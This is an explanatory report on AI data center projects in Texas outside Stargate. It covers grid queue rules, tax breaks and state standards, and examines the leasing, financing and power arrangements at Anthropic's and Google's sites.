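# AI data centers in Texas outside Stargate: Anthropic, Google, Meta and Tesla

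## What is being built in Texas outside Stargate, and what does the state offer?

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store and process data. Those built for artificial intelligence can use as much electricity as a city, and Texas has become a popular place to build them. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted 335 operating data centers in the state and 248 more in planning; only Virginia is a bigger market. The best-known Texas site, in Abilene, is the first large campus of Stargate, the program led by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Four other companies have separate AI projects in the state: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook; and the carmaker Tesla.

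| Company | Project in Texas | Date in 2026 of its reported pledge to meet the governor's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Data center capacity for its AI models | August 14 |
| Google | $40 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure across the state | August 12 |
| Meta | A data center planned for Northeast El Paso | August 10 |
| Tesla | Computers at its own factory near Austin | – |

Governor Greg Abbott announced Google's $40 billion investment in Texas in November 2025, The Texas Tribune reported the next summer. That figure is for the whole state, not the cost of any one campus. Meta's site was still a plan in August 2026, when Lopez (2026) reported on it in *Meta commits to Texas data center standards* for the El Paso station KVIA.

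### Megawatts and dollars

Builders state the size of a data center in megawatts (MW) of electric power, or in gigawatts (GW) of 1,000 MW each. The state's grid operator estimates that 75 MW can power 18,750 homes during the hours of heaviest use, which works out to 250,000 homes per gigawatt. The Tribune's figure is higher, at roughly 700,000 homes per gigawatt, because it is based on average use over a year.

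A campus's "1 GW" may refer to its grid connection or to its critical IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other building needs. A hypothetical site with a 1 GW grid connection might have 750 MW of critical IT capacity. Many sites are also built in stages, so a site may not reach its stated capacity for years. Some of these sites will house a training cluster, a large group of linked chips that work together to build one AI model. Running a finished model for users is easier to spread across several smaller sites than training is.

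The dollar figures are harder to compare. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion campus, and a tenant agrees to pay $1 billion a year for twenty years. News reports could then mention an $8 billion loan, a $10 billion project and a $20 billion lease. These add up to $38 billion, but they all describe one campus that cost $10 billion to build. The loan covers most of the construction, and the developer repays it from the rent. If the tenant had earlier pledged to spend money in Texas, the rent may count toward that pledge too. A pledge is the least definite of these figures because it can cover many sites and years and may not be backed by a signed contract.

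### Land, power and the queue for the grid

Developers come to Texas for cheap land, available power, fiber-optic lines and a lack of local restrictions on business, according to a guide for residents from The Texas Tribune (2026). Cities can keep a data center out through zoning, but counties cannot unless the state has given them that power, according to Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide*, which advises people who want to stop one. Few local officials can therefore refuse a developer who buys rural land outside city limits.

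Most of Texas, but not El Paso, runs on its own grid, largely separate from the networks that serve the rest of the country. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid, and the state's Public Utility Commission (PUC) oversees ERCOT. Gas, wind and solar plants supply most of the electricity.

By mid-2026, large users had requested more than 438 GW of grid connections in Texas, nearly 90% of it for data centers (ERCOT, 2026). The most the grid has ever delivered at once is about 85.5 GW, in August 2023. Much of the requested load will never be built. ERCOT expects some requests to fall through, and Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* notes that only a small fraction of the proposed load is running.

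ERCOT used to study grid connection requests one at a time, and a large new request could force studies of projects further along to start over. Under rules that became final on June 18, 2026, ERCOT now studies sites of 75 MW or more in batches, starting with Batch Zero. Projects with enough completed study work enter as "base load" and keep the capacity established by that work. Others enter as "studied load" and may get all or part of the capacity they requested, or a place in a later batch.

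*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a slide deck that ERCOT's chief executive showed to state representatives in August, listed about 205 GW as eligible for Batch Zero, of which some 65 GW qualified as base load. Another 274 GW had no study that met the entry requirements. Successful projects will receive a yearly allocation of megawatts for 2028 through 2032. When the rules took effect, ERCOT planned to give out allocations in spring 2027, require financial security and proof of site control around June, and publish a final transmission plan in the fall.

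Customers can ease the wait in two ways, both suited to a company with money and a tight schedule. They can generate power on site, which reduces what they need from the transmission lines and which ERCOT counts in their favor. They can also let ERCOT reduce their consumption whenever nearby lines are strained, in exchange for drawing some power before all the new lines are built.

### The tax breaks

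Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25% state sales tax on servers, software, cooling systems, emergency generators and electricity. The exemption saves $62.5 million on a billion dollars of servers, and the owner saves again each time it replaces them. It lasts up to 15 years at smaller sites and up to 20 at larger ones.

The Tribune's report on a July 2026 Senate hearing sets out the conditions. For a building of more than 100,000 square feet, the owner must invest $200 million over five years and create at least 20 jobs that pay 120% of the area's median salary. Buildings over 250,000 square feet have a separate category, which requires $500 million, 40 such jobs and a payment to reserve 20 MW of transmission capacity. These requirements are low for a company discussing investments of tens of billions of dollars. Renting does not necessarily disqualify a site, because the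 Texas Comptroller's *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes the owner of the building from its operator, though one company can be both.

The exemption cost the state $5.4 million in 2015. In 2025 the comptroller, who keeps the state's accounts, forecast a loss of $3.2 billion over two years. Brad Reynolds, the office's chief revenue estimator, told senators in July that the next estimate would be "significantly higher", because the office had approved 59 more certifications in 2026 and expected about ten new data centers a month. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks* cites committee testimony projecting $3.3 billion for the 2028–29 budget period. That is barely above the earlier forecast and hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning, so $3.2 billion for two years is best treated as a minimum.

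The state also knows little about what it gets in return for the tax exemption. Companies may claim the exemption at once and have five years to meet its terms. By July, the comptroller had audited 20 of 138 qualified data centers and found six in breach. At least four had failed to create the required jobs. Companies that break the terms must pay back the tax they saved.

Property tax goes to local governments rather than the state. A city or county can agree to forgive part of a project's property tax for some years, an arrangement called an abatement. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*, reported a study's projection that data centers will generate $5.1 billion a year for local governments by 2028 while keeping billions more in tax breaks. This revenue does not replace the sales tax the state loses, but it helps explain why a county with a tight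 budget might welcome a project that costs the state money.

### Senate Bill 6

In 2025, the Legislature set terms for large electricity customers in Senate Bill 6. The law applies to loads of 75 MW or more on the ERCOT grid, which includes any AI campus of the size discussed here.

Its first requirements apply at the application stage, when the developer must pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show that it controls the land, and put up financial security. The developer must also disclose what backup generators it will have and whether it has a similar request pending elsewhere in Texas. Disclosing similar requests lets planners avoid counting one data center several times. ERCOT (2026) listed the current paperwork in a presentation to the PUC: a deed, lease or option agreement as evidence of site control, and disclosures on permits, construction progress and power procurement.

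When supply runs short across the grid, ERCOT can tell large loads to switch to their backup generators or cut their use. Those that connect after 2025 must install equipment that allows them to be curtailed when ERCOT is already ordering blackouts. This emergency rule is mandatory, whereas in Batch Zero a customer volunteers to be flexible about local bottlenecks in order to connect sooner.

The last part of the law covers data centers beside existing power plants. A company that contracts with a plant next door gets electricity quickly, but it may also take away a plant that other Texans rely on. The law therefore requires ERCOT and the PUC to review such arrangements, and the PUC can impose conditions. Vegas told the House committee that the aim is to keep those plants available to everyone else in an actual or expected emergency. The rule covers only plants that existed before September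 1, 2025, which gives companies a fairly strong reason to build a new plant along with a data center.

### Governor Abbott's standards

When Abbott announced Google's investment in November 2025, he said Texas would become the "epicenter of AI development". The following June, he wrote to regulators and ordered the PUC to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). In July, the developer Diode dropped a data center project near Cedar Creek Lake, southeast of Dallas, after concluding that the project met neither the governor's directives nor local expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott's Standards* (2026).

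On August 3 Abbott went further and told the PUC and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any move forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project must disclose: its tax breaks and other public money, power and water sources, cooling technology, noise and light controls, and owners. Projects that fail to comply are to be denied a connection.

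The Texas Tribune counted at least 43 companies that publicly backed the audit before much was known about what it would involve. Meta promised on August 10 to pay its energy and water costs and to publish its use of both. The Office of the Texas Governor (2026) announced on August 12 that Google, CleanSpark and the data center developer Rowan would comply, and added Anthropic on August 14. Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative who wanted a moratorium, concluded from the companies' support that the rules were written for them. A Tribune analysis later found that Abbott had taken $9 million from donors with ties to data centers, including about $4.9 million from people who develop, own or operate them.

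The standards are only partly binding. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) reads the August directive as a check on existing requirements and a request for information, not as a moratorium. ERCOT has split the work into the same two parts. A large project that fails the eligibility verification or does not answer it loses its place in Batch Zero. On community impact, ERCOT plans to collect answers, write a report and identify in a confidential version the projects that did not respond. A company that broke a public promise of quiet fans and modest water use would be embarrassed, but the audit sets no penalty for that. Meta's El Paso site is outside ERCOT, so it does not risk losing a place in the queue.

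As part of the audit, ERCOT stopped approving the start of grid power for data centers of 75 MW or more while it verified them. The pause affected 17 large loads, with a combined eventual peak of 6,608 MW, that had cleared every other step and could have started by the end of 2026. Studies continued with the PUC's approval, according to a note the law firm Pillsbury sent its clients. ERCOT's two audit reports are due on December 10, and the PUC meets on December 17.

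### Opposition, and $343 million for small towns

Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner, told a rally at the state Capitol in July that Abbott should call a special session to regulate the industry, and Carol Alvarado, a Democratic senator, said the same that day. Local officials have less freedom to act. The Texas Tribune reported that Hood County, in North Texas, rejected a proposed pause on construction after a state senator threatened legal action. Water use is a common complaint, and the state has poor data on it. Only 155 of 377 facilities answered the PUC's questions about their water use on time.

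The companies have responded with more than $343 million in gifts and community investments across the state, according to *Data centers spend $340M to improve reputations in rural Texas* (Lozano Carver, 2026). The Tribune compiled the total from news releases, public meeting agendas and interviews with local officials. It says the total is likely an undercount because companies do not make every donation public.

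The items in the total range from a $10,000 barbecue for first responders in Medina County to $38 million from Rowan for Temple's water system, and include a $3 million water tower in the town of Turkey. Google gave millions to causes in the Haskell area, including a hospital and a pregnancy center. Some of the larger items are public works that a growing industry may need anyway, so "reputation" explains only part of the spending. The comptroller's old forecast put the sales-tax exemption at $1.6 billion a year, nearly five times the Tribune's total.

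### What could change in 2027

The tax exemption is the clearest target when the Legislature meets in January 2027. Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee and voted for the exemption in 2013, filed a bill to repeal it on November 10, according to KRIS 6 News' *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). Abbott had called for repeal in June, along with a requirement that new data centers add generation to the grid, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk*, Warner and Thornton (2026) warn clients of the law firm Holland & Knight that the exemption's application to existing projects will also be a target.

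The industry argues that the exemption pays for itself through jobs, local taxes and repeated investment. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, cited a study the coalition commissioned from the accounting firm PwC, which credits data centers with $65.8 billion of the state's economic output in 2024 and more than 103,000 direct jobs. Those totals don't show whether the exemption pays for itself, because they cover the whole industry, including any data centers that would have come to Texas without it. In July, several senators doubted that the companies need the exemption in its present form, though it was unclear whether they would vote to end it.

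A second bill would put much of the governor's list into law. Charles Perry, a Republican from Lubbock, filed Senate Bill 338 on November 14 with 15 joint authors, one of them a Democrat. The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026) gives the terms. New data centers would have to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water, or something equally water-efficient, unless they drew on sources such as brackish water or seawater. The PUC has testified that evaporative cooling uses about 3.8 times as much water as closed-loop cooling. Operators would report their water use every year, and the PUC could set statewide standards for noise, light and buffer zones. The bill would also cap local tax abatements at 50% of a facility's market value. Compliance would become a condition of connecting to the grid, so a company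 that violated the water or noise rules could lose its power supply.

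## Where in Texas will Anthropic's computers run, and who builds and pays for the sites?

Anthropic plans to rent its Texas data centers from other companies. Press reports and company statements connect it to four places in the state, and no public source shows its computers running at any of them yet. In 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan that included Texas, but none of the four places is confirmed to be part of it.

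| Site | Developer | Reported size | Reported money, and what it counts | Evidence that Anthropic is the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbard | Nexus Data Centers | 2,900 acres | About $16 billion in project financing | One unnamed source |
| Rockdale | Riot Platforms | 191 MW | $9.1 billion in rent over 20 years | Press reports name Anthropic |
| Corsicana | Riot Platforms | 910 MW | $28 billion in rent over 15 years | Tenant unnamed, but the same AI lab as at Rockdale |
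| Nueces County | Hut 8 | 350 or 700 MW | $35 billion for computing services | Press reports name Anthropic |

### The Fluidstack agreement

On November 12, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Fluidstack would build custom data centers for Anthropic in Texas and New York, with more sites to follow. The first would start up during 2026. Anthropic expected the project to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs, but did not say how the jobs or the money would be split between the states. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called this the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google.

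Fluidstack supplies computing capacity to AI labs, governments and businesses. Bloomberg described it as a UK company, but Fluidstack (2025) gave its headquarters as New York. It also promised an average salary of nearly $144,000 for the permanent jobs. Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack because the firm's agility would allow "rapid delivery of gigawatts of power". Neither company gave a reason for choosing Texas or named a town there.

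A year later, the Texas part of the deal still has no confirmed address. Fluidstack has leases at two campuses that might fit. One is at Abernathy, near Lubbock, where it had a joint venture with TeraWulf until TeraWulf left in 2026. The other is Cipher's Barber Lake site near Colorado City. No good source ties either campus to Anthropic, and Fluidstack has other customers, so the leases could be for them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a tally of Anthropic's commitments by Cape Fear Advisors, does list a TeraWulf lease, but it is for about 401 MW in Kentucky.

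In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, known as an S-1, to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic's first dedicated data center began operating in 2026 and that a Fluidstack company provides it with development and operations services. Anthropic did not say where the facility is.

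The prospectus also helps explain the $50 billion "investment". Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, its commitments under signed leases still to begin grew from $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion. These company-wide totals cover much more than Texas, but they suggest that most of Anthropic's money will reach the Texas sites as rent over many years, while landlords and their lenders pay for construction.

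Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct. Its partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases what it needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic aims to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it and invest in it but also compete with it. Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that Macquarie (2026) announced in August, follows the same pattern. Funds run by Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will own the sites, and Anthropic will be the main tenant.

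Anthropic leases many of its chips too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a company set up for the deal buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly for data centers in Texas and three other states. Cape Fear Advisors puts that company's debt at about $35 billion and says Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips, guarantees $29 billion of it.

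### Hubbard: a gas-powered campus with Google behind the debt

Nexus Data Centers is building a 2,900-acre campus with its own gas-fired power plant in Hubbard, a small city about 70 miles south of Dallas. *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) summarizes the account of one person familiar with the project, who told Bloomberg that Anthropic will be the main tenant. Eagle Point Credit Management, an investment firm lending to the project, describes the power as behind-the-meter, meaning the campus will generate its own electricity instead of drawing it from the grid.

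The same person put the financing at roughly $16 billion. Most of it appears to be senior debt, whose lenders have the first claim on the project's income. Google has guaranteed this debt. Dunya News' *Google backs $15bn Texas AI data centre project for Anthropic* (2026) gave a total of $15 billion in late July, which is about $16 billion minus the next layer of financing.

That layer is a mezzanine loan of about $1.3 billion, in which Eagle Point is the largest investor. Mezzanine debt ranks below senior debt and usually pays more interest because it is riskier. Eagle Point calls this a "HoldCo" loan, which normally means that the borrower is a holding company that owns the project company. Such a borrower can pay its lenders only with what the project company has left after paying the senior lenders. Anything that Nexus and its partners have invested as owners ranks last.

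While Anthropic pays rent, the money covers running costs, then the senior debt, then the mezzanine loan, and the owners keep the rest. If the rent stopped, the owners would lose first and the mezzanine lenders second. Suppose the senior lenders were owed $14.7 billion and the campus could be sold for only $10 billion. The senior lenders would take the $10 billion and ask Google for the other $4.7 billion, assuming its guarantee covered the whole debt. Eagle Point and its fellow lenders would lose their $1.3 billion, and the owners would lose everything they invested.

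Google's guarantee therefore protects the senior lenders, and it helps Nexus because those lenders can rely on Google's credit as well as Anthropic's. Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relays a June report in The Information, from before the Hubbard financing, that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary US leases with a combined capacity of over 1 GW and had talked to Google about financial support for them. Google has an interest in helping because it owns part of Anthropic and sells it chips and cloud computing. Forlini puts Google's potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure at $20 billion, compared with Broadcom's $42 billion. If the Hubbard guarantee counts toward Google's $20 billion, the campus could account for most of it.

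The power plant is a longer-term risk because a gas plant built for one customer is harder to reuse than chips, which a lender can resell if a tenant leaves. Global Data Center Hub sees this problem across Anthropic's power deals. According to the prospectus, some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20 years, and their charges rise annually. These agreements include "take-or-pay" terms, under which Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the computing capacity, and they pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. Whether the Hubbard contract has these terms is not public. If it does, Anthropic rather than Nexus will pay more when gas becomes expensive, and it will have to keep paying through several generations of chips.

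### Rockdale and Corsicana: renting from a bitcoin miner

Riot Platforms is known for mining bitcoin, which means running many computers to earn new coins. Insider Monkey's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) & CleanSpark (CLSK)* reports that Anthropic is leasing 191 MW at Riot's campus in Rockdale, northeast of Austin, for $9.1 billion over 20 years. That averages $455 million a year, or about $2.4 million per megawatt per year.

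Anthropic's rent at Rockdale almost certainly leaves out the chips, which will cost far more than the space they occupy. The rent is close to the price of a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no computers, which 22V Research (2026) estimates at about $2 million per megawatt per year. Recent deals that include Nvidia's newest chips cost about $16 million.

A bitcoin mine is useful to an AI company mainly because of its grid connection. Mining uses so much electricity that a large miner already has land, substations and permission to draw hundreds of megawatts by the time an AI tenant arrives. The old buildings may be worth little, because AI chips run hotter, need better network links and can't simply be shut off whenever power is expensive. But the landlord can replace a building faster than a newcomer can get through ERCOT's queue for a new grid connection.

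Riot has good reason to make the switch. In the third quarter of 2026, its mining revenue fell to $116 million from $160.8 million a year earlier, mostly because the average bitcoin price dropped from $114,361 to $70,855. In the first nine months of the year, it sold 20,264 bitcoins for about $1.5 billion, mainly to pay for data centers. These figures come from Riot's November 4 results, as reported in 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026).

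Riot announced a much bigger lease the same day, for 910 MW of critical IT capacity at Corsicana, south of Dallas. The lease runs for 15 years and is worth about $28 billion. Riot described the tenant only as a "frontier AI lab", but according to 品傳媒, the same lab had already leased space at Rockdale. If Insider Monkey is right about the Rockdale tenant, Anthropic is also the tenant at Corsicana, and the two leases together give it 1,101 MW for about $37 billion in rent. Two five-year extensions could raise the Corsicana total to about $54 billion.

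The lease favors Riot, the landlord. Rent averages about $1.8 billion a year, or $2 million per megawatt, and the tenant owes rent on all 910 MW even if it uses less. The tenant also pays nearly all the running costs, so Riot expects to keep about 99% of the rent as operating income. Construction should cost about $5.5 billion. Riot will contribute $2 million per megawatt, or $1.8 billion. Project loans are supposed to provide the other $4 million per megawatt, and the lenders will have no claim on Riot's other assets. If Riot can't get the loans, the tenant will provide the money and deduct it from its rent.

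Over 15 years, the tenant will pay about five times what the site costs to build. A buyer with plenty of time could presumably spend less by developing its own campus, so the tenant is probably paying much of the premium to get power sooner. Riot plans to deliver the first 400 MW in September 2027, another 200 MW in January 2028 and the last 310 MW that July. Rent on each phase starts no later than 60 days after Riot hands over the powered site.

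### Nueces County: a chain of four companies

The most complicated arrangement is in Nueces County, on the Gulf coast around Corpus Christi. Hut 8, another company with roots in bitcoin mining, is developing Beacon Point, a 1 GW campus there. The chipmaker Nvidia holds the lease, according to *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Lambda, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, will run the data center with Nvidia's chips and rent the computing capacity to Anthropic for $35 billion.

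Reports differ on how much capacity Anthropic gets. The Korean article gives 700 MW, while Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) gives roughly 350 MW. The lower figure fits better with the price of a similar deal in West Virginia, where Anthropic agreed to pay another cloud company, Nscale, $45 billion for 460 MW, or about $98 million per megawatt over the life of the contract. The Lambda deal comes to $100 million per megawatt at 350 MW, but only $50 million at 700 MW.

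The larger number may refer to Nvidia's lease instead. Hut 8 valued its 15-year base lease at about $19.6 billion, according to TechNews 科技新報's *卡位 AI 算力市場！傳輝達豪砸 500 億美元承租德州資料中心* (2026). The article cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia was the tenant and that the lease could be worth up to $50 billion. Spread over 700 MW, the base rent would be about $1.9 million per megawatt per year, close to 22V Research's price for a powered shell. So Nvidia may be renting 700 MW and Anthropic using half of it, though none of the companies has confirmed that split.

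The $19.6 billion and the $35 billion overlap, because some of Anthropic's payments will probably be passed on to Hut 8 as rent. Anthropic pays much more per megawatt here than at Rockdale, but it doesn't have to obtain the chips or raise the money to buy them.

Local concerns are about water. The county was under Stage 3 drought restrictions in June, when *Beacon Point AI* (Hofmann, 2026) reported on the project. Hut 8 promised that the project would use closed-loop cooling and no municipal water.

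### Gas generators without a known destination

Anthropic has also begun to buy power equipment itself. In late September 2026, it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators for its data centres, FT reports*). The size of the order comes from one unnamed source, and both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times. The newspaper called the order the largest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company.

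The seller, OnePWR Solutions of San Antonio, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but instead took over the orders and the installation work. This put it two years ahead of a buyer placing a new order. The price is $2 million per megawatt, about what Corsicana's tenant will pay in rent for one year. The total is seven times what Anthropic spent on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

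The generators' destination is not public. OnePWR's San Antonio address is weak evidence that they will go to a Texas site, since generators can be shipped anywhere. None of the four Texas sites is an obvious destination. Nexus is already financing a power plant at Hubbard, and Riot's sites are valuable because of their grid connections. The generators could still provide backup power at one of these sites, or supply a Texas site that Anthropic has not announced.

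### Who pays if electricity prices rise

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. It said data centers can raise prices by requiring new transmission lines or substations, whose cost could fall on other customers, and by adding demand, which can push up the market price of power.

The first kind of cost is fairly easy to find, because utilities keep records of what they build and for whom. The second requires an estimate of what electricity would have cost without the data center, and honest analysts could reach different answers. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) described the promise as covering the full cost of the electricity the data centers use. That is a different commitment, because a company can pay its own bill in full and still raise other customers' bills.

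For Texans, the promise matters most at sites that use the public grid. A campus that stays off the grid, as Hubbard is meant to, should need few new power lines that other customers would have to pay for, though it will still compete with them for gas. Anthropic repeated the promise in its prospectus and included in it the grid infrastructure its data centers need. It also disclosed that it had guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center landlord's power purchase contract, but did not give the location.

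### Why Texas?

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it chose Texas. Its contracts are the best evidence, and they suggest that it wanted early access to power. Riot offers sites that already had large electricity supplies for mining. Nexus offers a new gas plant, which avoids both the wait for a grid connection and the Senate Bill 6 review. Anthropic has also told investors that demand for its models exceeds its computing power and that it has underestimated its needs before, which is consistent with wanting power early.

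Anthropic may have ended up in Texas because the state had more large sites with power available soon, and it may not have been looking for Texas in particular. The developers chose these locations, and Riot was mining bitcoin at its sites before it had an AI tenant. Anthropic has signed similar deals in West Virginia and Kentucky, where neither ERCOT nor the Texas tax exemption applies.

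## What is Google building with its $40 billion, and how will it be powered?

Google has guaranteed the debt on Anthropic's Hubbard campus and is also building its own data centers in five Texas counties. On November 14, 2025, it pledged to invest $40 billion in the state through 2027. The new campuses are all in the Panhandle or the farm country southeast of it, and at least three will be beside power plants.

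### Three campuses, then five

The pledge began with three new campuses, one in Armstrong County and two in Haskell County, The Texas Tribune reported at the time. It also covers expansion at Google's existing sites in Ellis County, south of Dallas, according to Business Chief's *What is in Google CEO Sundar Pichai's $40bn Texas Plan?*. Google's *Texas* web page now lists two more campuses, at Pampa and in Wilbarger County, but still gives the total as $40 billion.

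Work has started at most of the campuses. In a joint announcement with Google in June, Intersect (2026), a power developer that Google bought in March, listed campuses in Armstrong, Haskell and Wilbarger counties as under construction. Levin (2026), in *Google, Intersect Power Highlight Meitner Energy Center in Texas*, described the second Haskell campus as still in development.

| Site | State of work in 2026 | Reported size | Power |
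|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight, Armstrong County | Two buildings up by February, four more under way | About 1 GW of critical IT capacity | Grid and an existing wind farm; gas plant proposed |
| Haskell County, first campus | Under construction | – | New solar farm and batteries next door |
| Haskell County, second campus | In development | – | – |
| Pampa, Gray County | Under construction since late 2025 | Up to 840 MW | New wind, solar, batteries and gas |
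| Wilbarger County | Under construction | – | – |
| Midlothian and Red Oak, Ellis County | Operating; Midlothian is adding a fifth building | – | – |

Google has not broken down the $40 billion by site, and outside estimates for just two of the sites total more than that. Levin's employer, the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, values the Pampa project at about $14 billion. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* puts the original plan for the Armstrong County campus at $29 billion. Either estimate may include chips or work after 2027, and Google may have changed the Armstrong plan. The pledge is best understood as about two years of spending in Texas, which may not be enough to finish all the campuses.

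### How Google took over Goodnight

The developer Crusoe started the Armstrong County campus, called Goodnight, on former ranch land near Claude, about 30 miles southeast of Amarillo. Crusoe's 2024 application for county tax relief used building designs from Stargate, according to Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026), but the campus went to Google instead.

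*Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) explains that Google controls the main site through a "synthetic lease" financing led by Bank of America. In a typical synthetic lease, lenders fund a company that owns the property, and the tenant pays rent that covers the lenders' interest. When the lease ends, the tenant can buy the property or have it sold. If it sells at a loss, the tenant must cover much of that loss. Google can therefore avoid paying for all the construction upfront while taking on most of an owner's risks. Trinetti counted $3.6 billion of construction by September 2026.

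The design has six buildings with about 1 GW of critical IT capacity. According to the *Crusoe* listing in Baxtel's data center directory, the first two buildings have about 485,000 square feet each and the other four about 805,000 each, with completion dates through 2027.

### What "netting" against a wind farm means

The PUC has approved 525 MW of grid load for Goodnight. Webb's *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* (2026) reported that commissioners voted 5–0 for the first 265 MW in April. They approved another 260 MW in July, according to the PUC order summarized in White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Both loads share a grid connection with a 265.5 MW wind farm owned by another company. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) confirms the sizes of the first load and the wind farm.

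Netting means ERCOT bills the site for the difference between what the data centers use and what the wind farm produces. If the data centers use 265 MW while the wind farm produces 200 MW, the site draws 65 MW from the grid. The arrangement reduces how much electricity the site takes from the grid over a year, but when the wind stops, the site still draws all 265 MW.

With both loads at full power, the grid would have to supply 259.5 MW even in a strong wind, and much more in most hours. GridInfo's *Goodnight* page lists the wind farm's annual output as 796.9 gigawatt-hours, an average of about 91 MW, or 17% of the combined 525 MW load. The wind farm opened in 2024, so using it for the campus moves some existing wind power from other customers to Google without adding new power to the Texas grid.

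### When ERCOT can shut Goodnight down

Because the wind farm is an existing plant, Senate Bill 6 required a review of the arrangement, and the PUC approved it with conditions. When ERCOT expects a shortage, it tells the wind farm and the data centers to get ready. If grid conditions get bad enough, it orders the data centers to stop using grid power within 30 minutes, and the wind farm must send its full output to the public grid. The data centers may keep running on backup generators. They are not paid for cutting their grid use and cannot join the programs that pay other customers to do so.

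Crusoe and its partners accepted that the first load would have to shut down but opposed the condition on the second. They argued that ERCOT would be counting the wind farm's 265.5 MW capacity twice if it could turn off 525 MW. The PUC disagreed in July. If only the first load shut down when the wind was strong, the second would use 260 MW of the wind farm's output and leave 5.5 MW for everyone else. ERCOT also warned that, without the condition, developers might pair a huge data center with a token generator and keep most of the data center running through an emergency.

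The PUC's reasoning is convincing when the wind is blowing, but the developers have a better case in calm weather. ERCOT can then turn off 525 MW without paying for it, even though the wind farm has little or no power to return to the grid. Ensign Infrastructure, which replaced Crusoe as the electricity customer, called this a free service to the grid, according to Latitude Media.

Crusoe also said its computers need at least an hour to shut down safely, and a faster stop could damage servers and destroy unfinished work. The PUC treated this as a business risk that the developers had accepted in exchange for a faster connection, but asked ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". Google has agreed to reduce or shift up to 1 GW of its data centers' demand under contracts with five utilities outside Texas, but moving some work away from peak hours is easier than stopping a whole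 campus in half an hour.

Chris Talley of GridTracker told Utility Dive that the July order effectively requires enough backup power to carry the whole load. Cleanview found 173 diesel generators in the campus's plans, with a combined capacity of 519 MW, almost exactly the approved grid load. The order's conditions will be reviewed three to five years after it was issued, so they may change while Google is still using the site.

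### The gas plant

The 525 MW has to power cooling as well as computers, so it can support at most about half of the planned campus. Crusoe wants to supply much of the rest with a 933 MW gas plant. In January 2026, it applied for a state permit for 20 turbines, which would run buildings 5 and 6 without a grid connection and provide backup for building 4. Cleanview, which obtained the application, reports that the plant could emit up to 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is more than an average coal plant emits, according to Latitude Media.

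The plant did not have its air permit when Trinetti wrote about it in late September, and its water supply was unsettled. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality listed Crusoe's application as pending in *Resumen en Lenguaje Sencillo del Permiso Inicial de Revisión de Nuevas Fuentes*, a plain-language notice in Spanish. According to Baxtel's entry for building 6, Texas paused state permits for data center projects, including this one, in September. The project has firm space on a gas pipeline from December 2026, which suggests the developers still expect to build the plant.

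Google has been careful to keep some distance from the gas plant. In the spring, the company confirmed that it had an agreement for the wind power but no contract for the gas. A person familiar with the talks told Cleanview that the two companies were still negotiating how much gas power Google would use. Latitude Media noted that using Ensign, a separate company for the wind-linked part of the campus, could legally separate Google's wind contract from the gas plant's emissions.

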